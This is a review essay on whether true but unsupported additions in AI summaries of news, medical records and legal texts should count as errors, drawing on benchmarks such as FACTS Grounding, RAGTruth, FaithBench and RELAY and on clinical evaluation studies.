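The answer depends on what readers expect from the summary. A lawyer who reads a summary of a witness statement assumes that the witness said everything in it, so an addition misleads the lawyer even if it is true. A patient reading about a treatment may not care whether a helpful definition came from the original paper. Researchers have argued both for and against counting such additions as errors, and benchmark developers usually write one of these standards into the scoring rule.

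### The case for allowing true additions

Maynez and colleagues found that few of the early systems' unfaithful summaries were true, but they still accept true additions "if they lead to better summaries". They reason that people who summarise in their own words draw on what they already know. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience needs. They also noted that researchers had reached no consensus on whether to accept such additions.

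Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can help readers understand a summary. A reader who has never heard of Mr Juncker can't tell why his views on asylum quotas matter unless the summary adds that he is President of the European Commission. A measure that treats every addition as a mistake penalises that title as much as an invented one.

Dong and colleagues add that an editor can often trace such facts to a public database, as with the Wikidata entry that places Wimblington in Cambridgeshire.

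XSum is weaker evidence of what human summarisers do than it seems, though. Its reference summaries are the opening sentences of articles, and a fact in one may count as outside knowledge only because the dataset's creators removed that sentence from the article. Plain-language medical summaries are better evidence, because in those that You and Guo examined, the reviews' own authors had often chosen to add explanations that the abstract lacked.

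### The case for rejecting them

Most readers of a summary assume that each sentence comes from the source. If an article about the Eiffel Tower closing never mentions Paris, a summary that adds "in Paris" overstates what the article contains, but does no harm. But if a summary of a patient's note adds that the patient has diabetes, another doctor may rely on a diagnosis that nobody made.

The reader also can't see which statements the model added. Suppose a summary contains ten statements from an article and two from the model's memory, one true and one false. To find the false one, the reader has to check all twelve against the article, which takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save.

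A third argument is that true and false additions come from the same process. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count a statement as a hallucination if the supplied material doesn't mention it, even if it may be true. Their examples are the name of a local officer and the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reason that language models often get such details wrong, partly because the models' knowledge goes out of date, as with the summariser that kept calling Joe Biden vice president.

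This argument is a much better reason to ban added dates than added places, because the dates that BART added were usually false or unconfirmed, while the places were usually true. The argument also becomes somewhat weaker as models improve, although readers may check a summariser less if it is usually reliable.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a true statement that is clearly an error in a summary. If a passage says that "water has a smell", a summary saying that water is odourless is true but misreports the passage. A teacher who relied on such a summary of a pupil's essay would not learn that the pupil had made a mistake.

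The "in Paris" summary adds to its article without changing anything in it, while the water summary replaces one of the passage's claims with its opposite. Someone can consistently allow additions and reject silent corrections. Maynez and colleagues did this in practice, since their annotators failed any summary that contradicted its article. The labels in *FaithBench* are less clear. The water summary could count as "benign", because world knowledge supports it, or as "unwanted", because that label includes statements that the passage contradicts.

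### Explanations for patients

The case for allowing additions is strongest in medical summaries for the public, because scientific abstracts seldom define their terms. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training each read six summaries of medical reviews. Experts wrote the first three in plain language. For each of the other three, the reader asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary to suit that reader.

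Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the experts' summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. Of the 50 readers, 27 did better and 13 did worse. This doesn't show that the added explanations helped, because the personalised summaries also differed in length and style, the readers had already discussed the abstract with a chatbot, and everyone read the experts' summaries first. Five readers' scores fell by more than a point, and Chan and colleagues found that speculative elaboration may have caused some of these drops.

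They also had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader. The table covers three of the models. It shows how often they supplied the kinds of help readers had asked for, such as definitions, and how many of their explanatory claims an automatic judge could verify against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research.

| Model | Requested help supplied, without and with a profile | Explanatory claims verified, without and with a profile |
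|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33%, 55% | 64%, 51% |
| GPT-4o | 23%, 31% | 67%, 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | 24%, 38% | 61%, 51% |

When given a profile, the models gave readers more of what they wanted, but only about half of the explanatory claims could be confirmed. An unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false, since five passages may not cover it. Even so, a reader's wish for an explanation justifies additions only if somebody checks them.

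Readers are unlikely to do that checking themselves. They rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including faithfulness, but their ratings barely correlated with how much they had understood.

### Notes for doctors

Additions to a clinical record are riskier because the next doctor may act on them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 by having it summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits. The prompt included an instruction to leave out anything that was not in the notes, but doctors found unsupported material in 42 of the summaries.

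Their table lists 48 such additions. In 15 of them, GPT-4 had filled a gap left where identifying details were removed from the researchers' data, which would not happen in ordinary hospital use. Of the other 33, 27 were plausible additions about follow-up appointments, instructions, medication plans or when to return. For example, one summary mentioned follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, which the note did not.

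If a summary of a medical visit includes "Come back if the pain gets worse", it implies that the doctor gave that advice. The advice is sensible for many patients, but that doesn't show that the doctor gave it. The doctor may have said it without writing it down, which would make the statement true but unsupported. Otherwise, the record shows a warning that the patient never received.

An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. Unsupported additions averaged 0.42, less than omissions (0.67) or inaccuracies (0.70). But one addition, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, was rated 6. Most additions had little potential for harm, but a doctor reading only the summary could not have identified the dangerous one.

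An added reason can mislead as much as an added diagnosis. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a machine-written summary of a simulated patient record in which a doctor raised the dose of a diabetes drug because of "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A doctor who believed the summary might think the disease was progressing and prescribe more. *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, an article on hospital documentation, warns that such additions can appear in otherwise acceptable text.

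### The case for clinical inference

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito Research (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that writing a clinical note requires interpretation. In their example, a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and daily use of ibuprofen. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for bacteria that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The machine-written note lists "Peptic ulcer disease". Vachhani and colleagues consider this a valid inference and think that penalising it would push models towards notes that are faithful but clinically incomplete.

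A language model judged notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. When it had to reject anything the conversation didn't state, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences and consult medical reference data, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% found by human annotators.

The drop is larger than a strict standard should produce, because the strict judge rejected some ordinary paraphrases, such as "nausea without emesis" for a patient who felt sick but had not vomited. A sensible strict judge would accept those. The lenient judge and the humans had similar averages, but they may not have rejected the same claims.

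The sample note contains a more worrying addition. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, but the patient never says how much he smoked. A check on numbers would probably miss this added claim because the number matches the conversation.

The diagnosis would be easier to defend if the note had called it "likely" or "suspected". The doctor evidently suspected an ulcer, so either word would have recorded the doctor's reasoning, while "Peptic ulcer disease" on its own reads as a settled finding.

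Other inferences are harder to classify. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a psychiatrist who had asked a patient about hearing voices was pleased that the software wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The phrase is a fair translation of the exchange, but the study warns that it could imply an assessment that never took place.

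Researchers who evaluate clinical summaries use quite different rules for such cases. The prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026) bars the annotating model from relying on clinical knowledge or plausible inference. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) covers summaries for patients, and its instructions allow "general medical knowledge or advice" but count unsupported facts as errors. The table applies the three rules to two invented additions to the insulin note.

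| Rule | "The patient has diabetes." | "People who take insulin should watch for low blood sugar." |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenticSum* | Error | Error |
| *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* | Error | Allowed |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The middle rule seems the most sensible for patients. Anyone can look up whether general advice is true, but a claim about a particular patient can be checked only against that patient's record, which doesn't contain the claim.

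The same distinction applies to legal and news summaries. A summary of a judgment can explain what an appeals court is without doing harm. But suppose a witness says that a driver left a bar at midnight and crashed ten minutes later, and the summary calls him drunk. He may well have been, but a lawyer who quotes the summary will attribute to the witness an accusation she never made. Similarly, if a news summary adds a motive, anyone who quotes it will attribute to the reporter a claim that the reporter never made.

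### What the scoring rules reward

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark applies one of the strictest rules. Each of its 1,719 tasks, which include summarizing documents and answering questions about them, comes with an instruction to use only the document. In one task, the user asks what the First Circuit concluded, and the document is about how US courts treat medical marijuana. The answer must leave out any later ruling that appears only in the model's training data.

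Jacovi and colleagues have language models judge each response. The judges mark the whole response inaccurate if a single claim needs support and lacks it, so a response with one true but unsupported addition gets the same score as one that is entirely invented. One of the judges' prompts forbids using world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", so "in Paris" might pass, but Mr Juncker's first name probably would not.

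A rule that counts true but unsupported statements as errors rewards leaving things out, and a model could exploit it by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also fail responses that don't properly answer the request, such as a summary of why a company's revenue fell that says only that the company "faced challenges". This check lowered scores by 1% to 5%. It discourages empty answers, but a model still gains nothing by explaining an unfamiliar term from its own knowledge.

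The judges don't apply the rule very precisely. When Cheng and colleagues updated the benchmark, they compared the new judges with human labels on 320 responses. For identifying inaccurate responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 46 out of 100 and GPT-5 had 50, so the judges may not penalize some true additions. On the FACTS suite's memory test, a model can earn credit for recalling the same fact that would make its response fail on this benchmark.

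*RAGTruth* also counts unsupported passages that might be true as hallucinations, but it gives them an extra tag so that anyone with a more lenient standard can exclude them. Its annotators marked unsupported passages in 17,790 responses by six models from 2023.

| Task | Unsupported passages | Tagged as possibly true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 2,927 | 846 | 29% |
| Describing a business from data | 9,290 | 907 | 10% |
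| Summarising news | 2,072 | 175 | 8% |

In the news summaries, the tagged share ranged from 6% for Mistral 7B to 23% for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 had only 60 marked passages. Removing the tagged passages would hardly change how these models compare. The choice of what to count matters more in *FaithBench*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models if only "unwanted" additions count, but ties for seventh if "questionable" and "benign" ones also count.

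Niu and colleagues justify their strict default by saying that applications of this kind usually tell a model not to state facts without support. But their own prompt for news summaries gives only a word limit and the article, so the models lost points for breaking a rule that wasn't in the prompt. A fairer benchmark would either state the rule in the prompt, as FACTS Grounding does, or score true additions separately.

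### Marking the additions

A summariser could also make clear what it has added. A summary of the water passage might read, "The passage says that water has a smell, although pure water is odourless." This reports the source correctly and corrects its mistake. A summary that adds Mr Juncker's title could put it in brackets with a link to a page that confirms it.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review article, similarly recommends that summaries of medical records name their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from the program's interpretation. A statement would then have to follow from the source alone unless it was marked, in which case it could also draw on the page it cites.

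Marking additions answers the strongest objection to them, since the reader can see which statements come from the source. It also keeps the benefit that Cao and colleagues want. But marking them accurately is difficult. When used as a detector, GPT-5 mostly mistook true additions for supported statements. A model that can't recognise its own additions will leave some of them unmarked, and readers may trust those more than they would in a summary with no marks.

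Writing in two stages might avoid this. A program could first summarise the document under a strict rule, then add background from retrieved pages and mark what it adds. Some additions would still get into the first summary, as the emergency department summaries show, but the program wouldn't have to work out afterwards where the background sentences came from.

A cited source can also be from the wrong time. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president when they wrote, but the XSum articles date from 2010 to 2017. If a summary of one of those articles had called Biden the president, a link to the Wikidata entry would have made that false addition look well supported.

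Current benchmarks give developers little reason to try any of this. Under the FACTS Grounding rule, a judge would probably fail a response that contains a marked addition, because the document still doesn't support the addition.

*RELAY* doesn't show whether marks help readers, because Chan and colleagues did not compare marked with unmarked additions. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same summary, with the marks removed for one group, and ask them which statements came from the source. Asking readers which version they preferred would be less informative, because readers' ratings in *RELAY* had little to do with what they understood.
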